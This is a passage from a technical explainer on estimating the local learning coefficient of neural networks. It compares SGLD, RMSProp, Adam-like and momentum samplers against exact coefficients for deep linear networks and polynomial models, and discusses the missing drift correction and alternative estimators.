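
### Early tests with two parameters

In the first version of their paper, Lau and colleagues aimed mainly to rank minima correctly by degeneracy. In one test, they used regression models that predict w₁^a·w₂^b·x, with both true parameters equal to zero. The loss is then proportional to w₁^(2a)·w₂^(2b), and the resolution formula gives λ directly. They drew ten datasets of 1,000 examples for each model and compared SGLD with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a more careful MCMC method that uses the full dataset. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

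| Model | True λ | No-U-Turn Sampler | SGLD | True λ minus the shift from data noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁x | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| w₂x | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| w₁w₂²x | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| w₁w₂³x | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Every average is too low. Most of the No-U-Turn Sampler's shortfall arises because noise in the data lowers the estimator by ν/log n, as we saw earlier. Lau and colleagues also estimated ν, the singular fluctuation, and subtracting ν/log n from the true λ gives values close to the No-U-Turn Sampler's estimates. SGLD's estimates fell further below these values in the two degenerate models. Its tether may have contributed, because at these settings it begins to act after about 2,000 of the 10,000 steps. With only ten datasets per model, though, the averages have standard errors of up to 0.04.

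A second test used the loss (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, up to a constant factor. This loss is zero along the line w₁ = 1, where λ = 1/2, and at the origin. Near the origin it grows like the eighth power of the distance, so the area within tolerance δ is proportional to δ^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Counting the directions along which the loss stays zero would wrongly give the origin the larger λ, since the line has one such direction and the origin, an isolated minimum, has none. Over 500 repetitions, the SGLD estimates clustered around the true values and were on average in the right order.

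The next test used the toy model of superposition, where hand-tuned estimates came close to the theoretical values at critical points with low loss. These models were far smaller than the networks of interest, and Furman and Lau pointed out that the original paper had not shown that the estimator was accurate in large networks.

### Aoyagi's formula

Deep linear networks became the standard test in 2024, when Miki Aoyagi published their learning coefficients for any number of layers. These networks compute only linear maps, but their losses are highly degenerate because many sets of matrices have the same product.

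For a network with N weight matrices, let s₀, …, s_N be the layer sizes, including the input and output, and let r be the rank of the true map. Write Δ_i = s_i − r for the excess size of layer i. We first choose a set of ℓ + 1 layers whose excess sizes add up to S, such that:

- every layer in the set has a smaller excess than every layer outside it
- S is at least ℓ times the largest excess in the set
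- S is less than ℓ times the smallest excess outside the set

If the set contains every layer, the first and third conditions hold automatically. The learning coefficient is then

λ = ½[r(s₀ + s_N) − r²] + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + ½P,

where P is the sum of Δ_iΔ_j over all pairs of layers in the set, and a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), with ⌈ ⌉ meaning rounding up.

Hitchcock and Hoogland's third condition uses the largest excess outside the set, but it should use the smallest. For layer sizes 3, 3, 4 and 100 and a true map of zero, their version would allow two sets, one giving the correct value, λ = 4, and the other giving 4.5. Their own networks have layers of equal size, so the error doesn't affect their results.

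The smallest interesting case is two 2×2 matrices. They have eight parameters, so an ordinary minimum would have λ = 4. The layer sizes are 2, 2 and 2, and the set contains all three layers, so ℓ = 2.

If the true map has rank 1, each excess is 1, so S = 3, P = 3 and a = 3 − 2(2 − 1) = 1. The formula gives

λ = 3/2 + 1/8 − 9/8 + 3/2 = 2.

If the true map is zero, each excess is 2, so S = 6, P = 12 and a = 6 − 2(3 − 1) = 2. Then

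λ = 0 + 0 − 36/8 + 6 = 1.5.

The first term of the formula is half the dimension of the set of maps with rank r. In the rank-1 case this term is 3/2, because the product can change in three independent ways while keeping its rank. The remaining 1/2 comes from two leftover weights, x and y, whose product must be zero. Their loss is x²y², which has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 2.

The formula also gives 13.5 and 17 for the two reduced-rank regression models that Watanabe used to test WBIC, and these match the exact values quoted earlier.

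When every layer has the same size s, the formula simplifies to

λ = ½r(2s − r) + (N + 1)(s − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N).

For layers of size 1,000 and a true map of rank 500, λ is 500,000 with one weight matrix, 468,750 with two and about 439,000 with forty. The network with forty matrices has 40 million parameters, so its λ is about 2 percent of d/2. Lau and colleagues computed the formula for randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and also found that λ fell with depth even though the number of parameters rose.

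### Random networks with up to 100 million parameters

Lau and colleagues used the settings listed earlier to compare SGLD estimates with this formula in networks of six sizes. They drew the number of layers, the layer sizes and the weights at random. Each weight matrix then had a 50 percent chance of being reduced to a random lower rank. They labelled random inputs with the network's own outputs, so its weights were an exact global minimum.

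The estimates followed the theoretical values for networks with up to 100 million parameters. Furman and Lau, who first reported the experiment, concluded that the method, when properly tuned, reliably measures the complexity of deep linear networks. This agreement with theory was much stronger evidence than the two-parameter tests provided.

The published comparison leaves out some failed runs. Four of the six size classes have 99 or 100 results, but the class with 10 million parameters has 93 and the largest has 54. Lau and colleagues say that computing resources determined the number of runs and that some runs failed because chains diverged, but they don't say how many diverged. They tuned the step size once per size class, and a few of the remaining networks had low MALA acceptance rates, which they think may indicate poor estimates. If the diverged networks had the steepest losses, the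 remaining networks are an easier test than the original sample.

They also plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each size class, but do not summarize its spread in numbers. The relative error is a stricter test than the main plot, which shows estimates against true values on logarithmic axes. If all layers have size s, every possible coefficient lies between about s²/4 and s²/2, so layer size alone determines λ to within a factor of two. On axes covering several orders of magnitude, even errors of 20 or 30 percent would look small.

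A more serious problem is that Aoyagi's formula gives only the global coefficient, while Lau and colleagues estimated the local coefficient at one randomly generated minimum. The local coefficient may be larger than the global one. They did not expect a large difference, but acknowledged that they didn't know.

In the 2×2 network, the local coefficient can differ from the value given by the formula. Suppose the true map is zero, the first matrix is the identity and the second is zero. Near this point, the product of the matrices is zero only if all four entries of the second matrix are zero, and the loss rises quadratically in those entries. The local coefficient is therefore 2, while the formula gives 1.5.

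The gap can also be large in bigger networks. For two 100×100 matrices, one with full rank and one with rank 10, the same argument gives a local coefficient of 5,000, but the formula gives 3,987.5. An accurate estimate would look 25 percent too high, and one that matched the formula would be 20 percent too low. Combinations like this are common in Lau and colleagues' procedure, because about half the matrices keep their full rank. A reference value that was too low could therefore have hidden underestimation by SGLD.

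The noiseless labels also made the test easier than real data would, because they kept minibatch noise small near w*.

### Minima with exactly known local coefficients

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the first weakness by constructing minima whose local coefficients they could calculate. They used results by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi about the sets of matrices that have a given product. Because these results require layers of equal size, all of Hitchcock and Hoogland's networks have layers of the same size s.

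Their *special parameters* are minima at which the local coefficient equals the global one. To make one, they choose a rank r between zero and s/2 and start with N copies of a diagonal matrix that has r ones and zeros elsewhere. They then change the basis of every layer with a random invertible matrix. This changes the individual weights but not λ or the multiplicity, because it is an invertible linear change of the parameters. The basis changes stretch or shrink any direction by at most a factor of 1.65, which keeps the weights at a reasonable size.

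For *generic parameters*, each starting matrix has a random number of ones, and the researchers shuffle its rows and columns. If the product of the matrices is zero, they redraw all the matrices. Once the product is nonzero, they apply random basis changes as before. These minima are usually less degenerate than the special minima, and their coefficients depend on how the matrices combine.

A rank pattern is a table of the ranks of all products of consecutive matrices, such as W₁, W₂, W₂W₁, W₃W₂ and W₃W₂W₁. If two parameters have the same rank pattern, a change of basis turns one into the other, so they have the same coefficient.

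A small change to the weights can raise a rank but can't lower one, so all minima near a given minimum have rank patterns at least as high in every entry. The highest of these patterns, called maximal, correspond to the separate pieces of the solution set that pass through or near the point. Each piece has a codimension, the number of independent conditions the parameters must meet to lie on it. The local coefficient is half the smallest codimension.

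For the 2×2 network with a true map of zero, the solution set has three pieces:

| Rank of first matrix | Rank of second matrix | Conditions | Codimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | the four entries of the second matrix are zero | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | the four entries of the first matrix are zero | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | the first matrix has determinant zero, and the second sends its one output direction to zero | 1 + 2 = 3 |

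When both matrices are zero, all three pieces meet. The smallest codimension is 3, so λ = 1.5, which matches Aoyagi's formula. When the first matrix is the identity and the second is zero, only the first piece is nearby, and λ = 2.

For larger networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland find the maximal rank patterns by integer optimization. They search for the valid rank pattern with the largest total, subject to the full product having rank r. They then add a constraint that excludes this pattern and all patterns below it, and repeat until no solution remains.

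The number of maximal patterns limits the size of the network. Two s × s matrices with product zero have s + 1 of them, one for each way of dividing s between the two ranks, and the number grows with depth. Each optimization is usually manageable, but larger networks have too many to solve. The generic tests therefore stop at about 10,000 parameters, with two to five weight matrices and layer sizes from 5 to 50. The tests at special parameters need only Aoyagi's formula, so they go up to 100 million parameters.

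### Results at special and generic parameters

On the small networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but consistently too low at special ones, where they also varied more. Increasing the step size didn't fix this and caused more runs to fail numerically. The preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated the coefficient at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why.

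Slow exploration probably explains much of SGLD's underestimate. At a special parameter, each leftover weight starts at zero, and the loss has no curvature in its direction until the others have moved away from zero. For example, consider a pair of weights with loss x²y², nβ = 72,400 and ε = 2×10⁻⁸, the step size Lau and colleagues chose for their largest networks. After 50,000 steps, x and y have each drifted by about 0.03, and nβ times the average loss is about 0.07, while the correct value is 0.5. At a typical generic parameter, other weights are already nonzero and supply the curvature, so the chain equilibrates much sooner.

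The resulting error depends on the rank. With five weight matrices, the leftover weights account for about 17 percent of λ when r = s/2 and all of it when r = 0. Wide layers reduce the error because many small products add up and create curvature faster than a single pair does. Multiplicity matters less. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that it exceeds 1 at special parameters, but a multiplicity of 2 lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 at this nβ.

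These results also change how we should read the earlier agreement, because SGLD can be accurate at one minimum of a network and too low at another, even when the network computes the same function at both. A test that mixes the two kinds of minima and compares the estimates at both with the global coefficient can't distinguish accurate estimates from low ones. We don't know whether SGLD stays accurate at generic parameters in larger networks, because nobody can yet compute the reference values.

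The new benchmark may still have the second weakness, a lack of label noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland's model allows Gaussian noise in the labels, but they subtract the loss at w* on the first batch instead of on the whole dataset. If each output has noise of variance σ², the error in the estimate is about nβσ²·√(2s/m), where m is the batch size. For layers of size 1,000 and batches of 500, this is 145,000σ². With λ around 440,000, keeping the error below 1 percent would require σ² below 0.03, so their labels were probably close to noiseless too.

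### Degeneracy that deep linear networks lack

In a deep linear network, the local coefficient always equals half the codimension of the solution set near the point. Hitchcock and Hoogland attribute this observation to Lehalleur and Rimányi and warn that it limits what we can infer about other models. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound.

The minima of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ form two crossing lines in a plane, so their codimension is 1 and half of it is 1/2. But the loss rises so slowly away from the line w₂ = 0 that λ = 1/4 there. Calculating λ for this loss requires knowing how fast it rises away from its minima, whereas for a deep linear network it is enough to know where the minima are. A sampler could therefore pass every deep linear test and still handle this kind of degeneracy badly.

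Networks with power activation functions can have it, as Graziani's one-neuron example showed earlier. Exact coefficients for more models of this kind would fill a gap in the tests.

### Exact values for two-parameter polynomials

The two-parameter algorithm from Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues can provide the known coefficients for these tests. It uses the Newton polygon of the loss. To construct the polygon, we plot each term x^α·y^β in the loss as the point (α, β), shade everything above and to the right of each point, and take the convex hull of the shaded region. In suitable coordinates, if the diagonal α = β enters this hull at (δ, δ), then the learning coefficient λ is 1/δ.

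The simplest network in their experiments multiplies two inputs by a matrix whose entries are θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² (twice) and θ₂². It has to learn the zero function, and its loss has the same coefficient as

(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴.

Here λ = 3/4, but the drawing gives this value only after a change of coordinates. With u = θ₁ + θ₂ as a new coordinate, the lowest terms are u² and a multiple of θ₁⁴, so the diagonal enters at (4/3, 4/3). In the original coordinates, expanding the square gives terms at (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so the diagonal enters at (1, 1) and suggests λ = 1. That value is too high because the drawing in these coordinates doesn't show that the loss hardly rises along the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 0. Half the codimension is also 1, since the only minimum is the origin, which has codimension 2. Even this small network has a kind of degeneracy that no deep linear network has.

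Alexander Varchenko introduced this approach in 1976, but for some polynomials the changes of coordinates never end. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that a finite number of steps is always enough, and show how to find λ even for these polynomials.

They then made the network deeper by using the same matrix repeatedly and raising the values between layers to a power. When that power is 2, the exact and estimated coefficients at the origin are:

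| Layers | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 ≈ 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 ≈ 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD underestimated the coefficient in every case it completed, including those with third and fourth powers, and it failed numerically in the largest case. Among the ten different networks with both a true coefficient and an estimate, the estimates put three pairs in the wrong order. In one pair, the true coefficients were 0.1875 and 0.15, but the estimates were 0.081 and 0.093.

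The researchers used the same settings throughout (γ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁵ and five chains of 10,000 steps), so these errors don't show the best that SGLD can do. They note that the estimates are sensitive to these choices. A random walk with these settings covers a distance of only about 0.3, and the tether would take 100,000 steps to act. In the deeper networks, the loss is so flat near the origin that the chain has to travel farther than 0.3 before the loss rises noticeably. Longer chains would probably reduce the error, and this can now be checked against the exact values.

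The experiment shows that untuned settings can give very inaccurate estimates, even with only two parameters. The error can also depend strongly on the model. The true coefficient fell by a factor of 31 from one layer to five, but the estimate fell by a factor of more than 100.

For shallow networks, the exact calculation took well under a second. With five layers and squared activations, it took 220 seconds, compared with 581 for SGLD on different hardware. With higher powers or more layers, some calculations did not finish within an hour. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest freezing all but two weights of a larger model and comparing the estimate for those two with the exact value. This would require a polynomial with the same coefficient as the model's loss. They can construct one for networks with power activations, but not for neural networks in general.

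### Tests in nonlinear networks

No one has derived exact coefficients for deep networks with the usual nonlinearities. Furman and Lau think no one can directly test the estimates' accuracy on these networks until mathematicians make substantial progress.

Furman and Lau tested whether the estimates change under the rescaling of ReLU layers described earlier, which changes neither the network's outputs nor λ. They varied the scaling constant over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same up to statistical error.

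This result depended on giving each layer its own step size, set by hand to match the rescaling. With matched steps and no tether, the sampler explores the rescaled network exactly as it would the original, but in different units. The test confirms that a suitable preconditioner restores the invariance, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because a method that was wrong by 50 percent in the original network would be equally wrong in all the rescaled ones.

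Modular addition is another indirect test, because we have some idea how complex the solution should be. To memorize an arbitrary table of answers for pairs of numbers modulo p, a network must store about p² entries. If it has learned the addition rule, it can represent each of the p inputs by a few sines and cosines, so the amount it stores grows only in proportion to p. A good complexity measure should reflect this difference.

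At a hackathon in October 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob applied the first version of the SGLD estimator to one-layer networks trained on modular addition. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* describes the experiments. Vaintrob thinks the estimates match the expected complexity very precisely for both memorizing and generalizing networks.

This is useful evidence because the networks are nonlinear and trained in the ordinary way. But it tests how the estimate grows with p, and an estimator that always returned half the true coefficient would show the same growth. The expected complexity also comes from understanding the algorithm, not from calculating λ.

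The results during training were harder to interpret. A reader of the post noted that the test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then dropped sharply, but could not tell from the learning coefficient curve when generalization began. The estimate did start to rise faster around that time. The reader suggested that the falling training loss could explain the faster rise, and a shrinking slope at the checkpoints would have that effect, as we saw earlier.

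## Other samplers

Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every parameter, so the steepest directions limit how fast it can explore the flat ones. By the earlier calculation, a chain of t steps covers a stiffness range of only about t/16. Preconditioned samplers widen this range by giving each parameter its own step size, and other samplers do it by adding momentum. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with two samplers of each type.

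### Step sizes set by hand

The simplest preconditioner multiplies the step size for parameter i by a fixed number A_i, which is equivalent to changing the parameter's units. The gradient step and the variance of the noise then both use εA_i in place of ε. In the argument for Langevin dynamics, this multiplies both flows by the same factor, so they still cancel at the same density.

The ReLU rescaling test described earlier, which Lau and colleagues also report, used such factors. If two consecutive layers have similar curvatures, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 makes the first layer's curvatures 10⁸ times larger than the second's. Plain SGLD would need about 1.6 billion steps to cover that range. Matching the step sizes to the rescaling avoids this problem, which is why the estimates stayed stable.

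The formulas printed with the experiment would not give this result. They leave the noise unscaled and swap the factors for the two layers. The correct factor is 1/r² for the layer that was divided by r and r² for the other. The code presumably used the correct scaling, since the estimates would otherwise have changed with r.

In an ordinary network we don't know the right factors in advance. Lau and colleagues note that a practical method has to learn them as it runs.

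### RMSProp and Adam

RMSProp is an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to SGLD. Each step of the version in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the average loss on the current batch.
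2. For each parameter, update a running average of the squared gradient, v_i ← b·v_i + (1 − b)·g_i².
3. Set that parameter's step size to ε_i = ε/(√v_i + c), where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Take an ordinary SGLD step with ε_i in place of ε, for the loss gradient, the tether and the noise.

Li and colleagues use b = 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 steps, and c = 10⁻⁵.

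This only partly evens out the curvatures. In a direction with curvature h, the samples typically lie about 1/√(nβh) from the minimum, where the gradient is about √(h/(nβ)). The step size is therefore proportional to 1/√h, but it would have to be proportional to 1/h for every direction to equilibrate at the same speed. RMSProp reduces a millionfold range of curvature to a thousandfold one, which requires 16,000 steps instead of 16 million. For the same reason, it would undo only part of the ReLU rescaling.

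The method also adjusts step sizes per parameter rather than per direction. If the loss is steep along w₁ + w₂ and nearly flat along w₁ − w₂, both parameters have equally large gradients and get the same small step size, so the sampler moves along the flat direction as slowly as before.

The starting value of v matters more for LLC estimation than for most uses of the sampler. Li and colleagues start v at zero. At a w* that fits noiseless labels exactly, the first gradient is also zero, so the noise in the first step would have variance ε/c, or 100,000ε. Hitchcock and Hoogland start v at 1, which keeps the early steps small.

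The Adam-like version also replaces the batch gradient with a running average of recent gradients, which smooths out batch noise from one step to the next. But over many steps, the averaged gradients add up to almost the same total as the original ones, so batch noise affects slow directions about as much as before.

Averaging makes the sampler respond late to its own movements, which is a drawback in steep directions. With Adam's usual averaging rate of 0.9, the finite step makes the variance in a direction of stiffness a too high by about 4.75ε_i·a, compared with ε_i·a/4 without averaging. That is 19 times the error, though the chain doesn't diverge any sooner.

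### Momentum

Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the chain a velocity p, which persists from one step to the next. A consistent form of the update, in the notation used for SGLD, is

p_{t+1} = (1 − α)·p_t − (ε/2)·∇U(w_t) + noise of variance αε,

w_{t+1} = w_t + p_{t+1}.

The friction α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the chain discards its velocity at every step, and the update is exactly SGLD. With less friction, small pushes in a consistent direction accumulate. At α = 0.1, the chain equilibrates ten times faster in flat directions than SGLD does at the same ε. It can also take slightly larger steps in steep directions, and the range of stiffness it can cover is about 19 times wider. Unlike RMSProp, this works in any direction, including those that mix many parameters.

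Batch noise also accumulates. At the same ε, it adds ten times as much variance to the samples for α = 0.1 as for SGLD. The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) is designed to correct this by adjusting the friction. The average squared velocity per parameter should be ε/2 in our units. If it is higher, the thermostat increases the friction, and if it is lower, the thermostat reduces it. But the whole network shares one friction value, so the method can't cool steep directions, where batch noise is usually strongest, without also cooling the others.

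Hitchcock and Hoogland's printed pseudocode for these two samplers needs correcting. It halves the gradient but not the noise, so a fully equilibrated chain would sample at twice the intended temperature, which would double the estimate, apart from the tether's effect. The thermostat also uses the length of the velocity vector where it needs the squared length, and it increases the injected noise along with the friction, which counteracts the friction's cooling effect. If the code has the same errors, tuning the step size could have hidden them, because a chain that explores too little underestimates the coefficient.

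### Results on deep linear networks

The main comparison used special parameters, the most degenerate minima, in networks of four sizes from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. For each size, Hitchcock and Hoogland generated 100 problems, ran one chain of 50,000 steps per problem, and kept the last 10 percent of the steps. All samplers used a million examples, batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n.

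They repeated this over a range of step sizes and recorded three things:

- the relative error, with its mean and standard deviation over the problems
- the share of runs that ended in NaN
- the order preservation rate, which is the share of pairs of networks that the estimates put in the correct order

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero. RMSProp and the Adam-like version stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less between problems. Plain SGLD was often diverging at its best step sizes. A wide range helps because we can't tune the step size against a known answer on a real network.

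The advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million, and less clear at 100,000. In the larger models, the two adaptive samplers also ordered the networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes. They did so even at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, so correct ordering doesn't mean the values are right.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to the Adam-like version because it fails more visibly. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's loss trace spikes and its estimates exceed d/2, the largest possible value, by orders of magnitude. The Adam-like version gets worse gradually, and its traces can look normal. The delayed response to steep directions would produce this pattern, since it inflates the variance well before the chain diverges.

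The ranking was different in the small networks that also had generic parameters. There, SGLD was weaker at special minima, while the adaptive samplers were weaker at generic ones. SGHMC and SGNHT did best across both kinds, although their estimates were less precise at the special minima. Nobody can yet test whether they would keep this lead at generic parameters in larger networks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest combining momentum with preconditioning, but they did not test it.

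### An attention head

To see whether the results carry over to a language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a four-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. They estimated the coefficient of individual heads during training, varying only one head's weights at a time, and compared SGLD with RMSProp at four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻³.

For the head shown, the second in the third layer, RMSProp gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. RMSProp returned NaN when the step size was too large, a warning sign that plain SGLD doesn't always produce.

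RMSProp's similar curves across step sizes are good evidence that it is easier to tune, but they can't show that its estimates are more accurate. Nobody knows the true coefficient of an attention head, and a sampler with a consistent bias would also produce similar curves at every step size.

### The missing correction term

Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025) give a reason to suspect such a bias. In *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, they show that samplers of this kind can draw from the wrong distribution even when they use the full dataset at every step and take vanishingly small steps.

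RMSProp's step size depends on where the chain is. If we double the step size in some region, the chain crosses it faster and spends about half as much time there. RMSProp takes its largest steps where gradients are small, which is near the minimum, so it collects too few samples there.

With one parameter, we can work out the resulting density. Let the step size at w be ε·G(w). The drift carries samples at a rate of −½G·U′·p, while the noise carries them at a rate of −½(G·p)′. These cancel when G·p is proportional to exp(−U), so

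p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w))/G(w).

Adding a drift of ½G′(w) restores the correct density. With many parameters, each with a separate step size, the correction for parameter i is half the derivative of its step-size factor with respect to w_i. These derivatives are zero when the factors are fixed, so the hand-set preconditioner needed no correction.

Li and colleagues include a correction term in their algorithm, but it is too small. They differentiate the running average v with respect to the current parameters, and only the newest gradient in that average depends on them. That gradient has a weight of 1 − b, or 0.01 at their default. Rensmeyer and Niggemann explain that Li and colleagues therefore considered the term negligible. But when steps are small, the last 100 gradients are nearly the same as the current one, so the step size still changes with the chain's position. Hitchcock and Hoogland's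 pseudocode omits the term.

Rensmeyer and Niggemann tested several samplers on a standard normal distribution, using 10 million steps of size 10⁻⁴ and b = 0.9. Besides Li and colleagues' method, they tested two relatives with more elaborate preconditioners, Shampoo and Monge, and an earlier Adam-based sampler. The results matched the densities they had derived, and the last two columns of the table follow from those densities. The last column treats the normal distribution as the posterior of a single quadratic direction, whose learning coefficient is ½.

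| Sampler | Factor multiplying the correct density | Variance (should be 1) | Estimated coefficient (should be 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | \|w\|^0.9 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Shampoo | \|w\| | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Monge | 1 + w² | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Earlier Adam-based sampler | exp(−\|w\|) | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The first two densities fall almost to zero at w = 0, where the correct density is highest. The Adam-based sampler has the opposite bias because it adds an adaptive push towards the minimum without changing the noise. The Adam-like sampler in the LLC benchmark also scales the noise, so its bias should resemble RMSProp's.

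For degenerate minima, the bias can hide the learning coefficient. For example, the loss w^(2k) has a true coefficient of 1/(2k) and a gradient proportional to w^(2k−1). Multiplying the correct density by the size of this gradient makes nβ times the loss follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Without the correction term, RMSProp would therefore give an estimate of 1 for w², w⁴ and w⁶, although their coefficients are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6.

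### Does it explain the overestimates?

The missing term raises the estimates, so it could account for the adaptive samplers' unexplained overestimates at generic parameters. But its size depends on two settings that Hitchcock and Hoogland don't report.

The bias depends partly on the averaging rate b, which sets the memory of the running average v. If the chain crosses a direction within that memory, v stays nearly constant and the bias mostly disappears. The bias is strongest in directions that take much longer to cross. Reducing the step size makes it worse because the chain then needs more steps to cross each direction.

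The other is label noise, which keeps the batch gradients from vanishing at the minimum and so also makes v more nearly constant. At the benchmark's settings, if each output has noise of variance σ², the batch noise contributes about 290σ² times as much to v as the full gradient does. The estimate for a quadratic direction would be twice the correct value without label noise, and about 10 percent too high at σ² = 0.03.

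The pattern across minima fits this explanation less well, because the bias should also affect special parameters, where the adaptive samplers overestimated only mildly, if at all. Slow exploration may have offset the bias there, since it made plain SGLD's estimates too low at the same minima. The one-parameter formula is also only a rough guide to a network in which each gradient depends on many weights. The missing term is a plausible cause of the overestimates, but nobody has tested whether it is.

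A simple test would be to learn the step sizes during burn-in and then freeze them, since fixed step sizes need no correction. If the overestimates disappeared after the chain had settled again, the missing correction term would be the likely cause.

### The fix and its cost

Rensmeyer and Niggemann multiply Li and colleagues' correction by 1/(1 − b), which restores its full size. Computing the correction requires second derivatives of the loss, which roughly doubles the time and memory of each step. LLC studies have continued to use the less demanding method. For example, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses Li and colleagues' sampler to estimate coefficients in reinforcement learning. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) notes that practical implementations usually omit the correction.

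Learning a fixed preconditioner first avoids second derivatives, but it can take a lot of computation and memory to handle directions that mix many parameters. *A Non-asymptotic Analysis for Learning and Applying a Preconditioner in MCMC* (2026) bounds the computation needed to learn one from the covariance of the samples. For d parameters, the bound grows at least as fast as d^(5/2), which is 10¹⁵ for a million parameters. The matrix would also have 10¹² entries, while using a separate step size for each parameter requires only d numbers.

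*Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang, 2025) uses one step size for the whole network but changes it during the run, shrinking it when recent gradients are large and lengthening it when they are small. The method weights each sample by its step size, because the chain takes fewer samples in regions it crosses with large steps. This removes the bias from the varying step size without computing second derivatives. The method builds on a momentum sampler from *A Langevin Sampling Algorithm Inspired by the Adam Optimizer* (Leimkuhler, Lohmann and Whalley, 2025).

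On a small network trained on MNIST, the method still worked at an average step size of 0.5, while plain SGLD diverged at step sizes between 0.45 and 0.55. It improved predictions slightly with a prior that favours sparse weights, but not with a Gaussian prior. Rajpal and colleagues did not estimate learning coefficients. Their proof assumes a globally Lipschitz gradient, which rules out linear networks with more than one layer. In LLC estimation, the method might prevent spikes when a chain enters a steep region. It wouldn't help a chain explore flat and steep directions at the same point, because all directions would still share one step size.

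## Other estimators

Instead of changing the sampler, we can keep its samples and change the formula that estimates the coefficient from them, mainly because the mean-loss estimator is very sensitive to errors in the reference loss. Several other formulas need no reference loss, and two further methods measure something related to the coefficient without averaging over a posterior.

### Two temperatures

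The average of nL_n(w) at inverse temperature β is nL_n(w*) + λ/β, plus smaller terms. Watanabe removes the unknown first term by subtracting the averages at two inverse temperatures, β₁ < β₂:

λ̂ = (E_β₁[nL_n(w)] − E_β₂[nL_n(w)]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

If both temperatures are fixed multiples of 1/log n, the estimate converges to λ as n grows, with an error of order 1/√(log n).

The subtraction makes the estimate noisier. For β₂ = 1.5β₁, the formula is 3β₁ times the difference between the averages. With the same number of independent samples per chain, the estimate's random error is about 3.6 times that of the mean-loss estimator. In the earlier case with a million examples, errors in batch losses contributed about 46 to the error of a mean-loss estimate, and here they would contribute about 190. Running both chains on the same batches in the same order should cancel much of the error from batch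 losses.

Watanabe also shows how to get both averages from one chain. We run it at β₁ and reweight the samples to imitate the colder distribution at β₂:

E_β₂[nL_n] = E_β₁[nL_n·exp(−(β₂ − β₁)nL_n)] / E_β₁[exp(−(β₂ − β₁)nL_n)].

The exponential gives more weight to samples with lower losses, which a colder chain would visit more often. Watanabe used this version for reduced-rank regression, with β₁ = 1/log n and β₂ = 1.5/log n. The average estimates for the six model sizes were between 97 and 100 percent of the exact coefficients.

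Those coefficients were at most 17, and reweighting gets much harder as λ grows. If nβ times the excess loss follows the gamma distribution from earlier, reweighting N samples from β₁ to 1.5β₁ leaves an effective sample size of only about (8/9)^λ·N. That is 20 percent of N for λ = 13.5, but a fraction of 10⁻⁵¹ for λ = 1,000, where the sample with the lowest loss would get nearly all the weight. At that λ, an effective sample size above N/3 would require β₂ to be only about 3 percent above β₁. Reweighting also needs an accurate loss for every sample. With single-batch losses, the random error in each weight's exponent would be about 1,600 in the same million-example case.

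### The variance of the loss

As β₂ approaches β₁, Watanabe's formula becomes a derivative. Imai uses this limit as the estimator:

λ̂ = (nβ)²·Var(L_n(w)).

To see why it works, recall that the first derivative of log Z(t) is −E[K], where K is the excess loss and t = nβ. Differentiating again gives

d²/dt² log Z(t) = E[K²] − E[K]² = Var(K).

If log Z(t) is approximately a constant minus λ log t, its second derivative, Var(K), is approximately λ/t², so t²·Var(K) ≈ λ. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so we don't need a reference loss.

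For K = w² on the whole line, Z(t) = √(π/t), so log Z(t) is −½ log t plus a constant. Its second derivative is 1/(2t²), and multiplying by t² gives exactly ½ at every t. The samples w are Gaussian with variance 1/(2t), so w² has variance 2·(1/(2t))² = 1/(2t²), which matches the second derivative.

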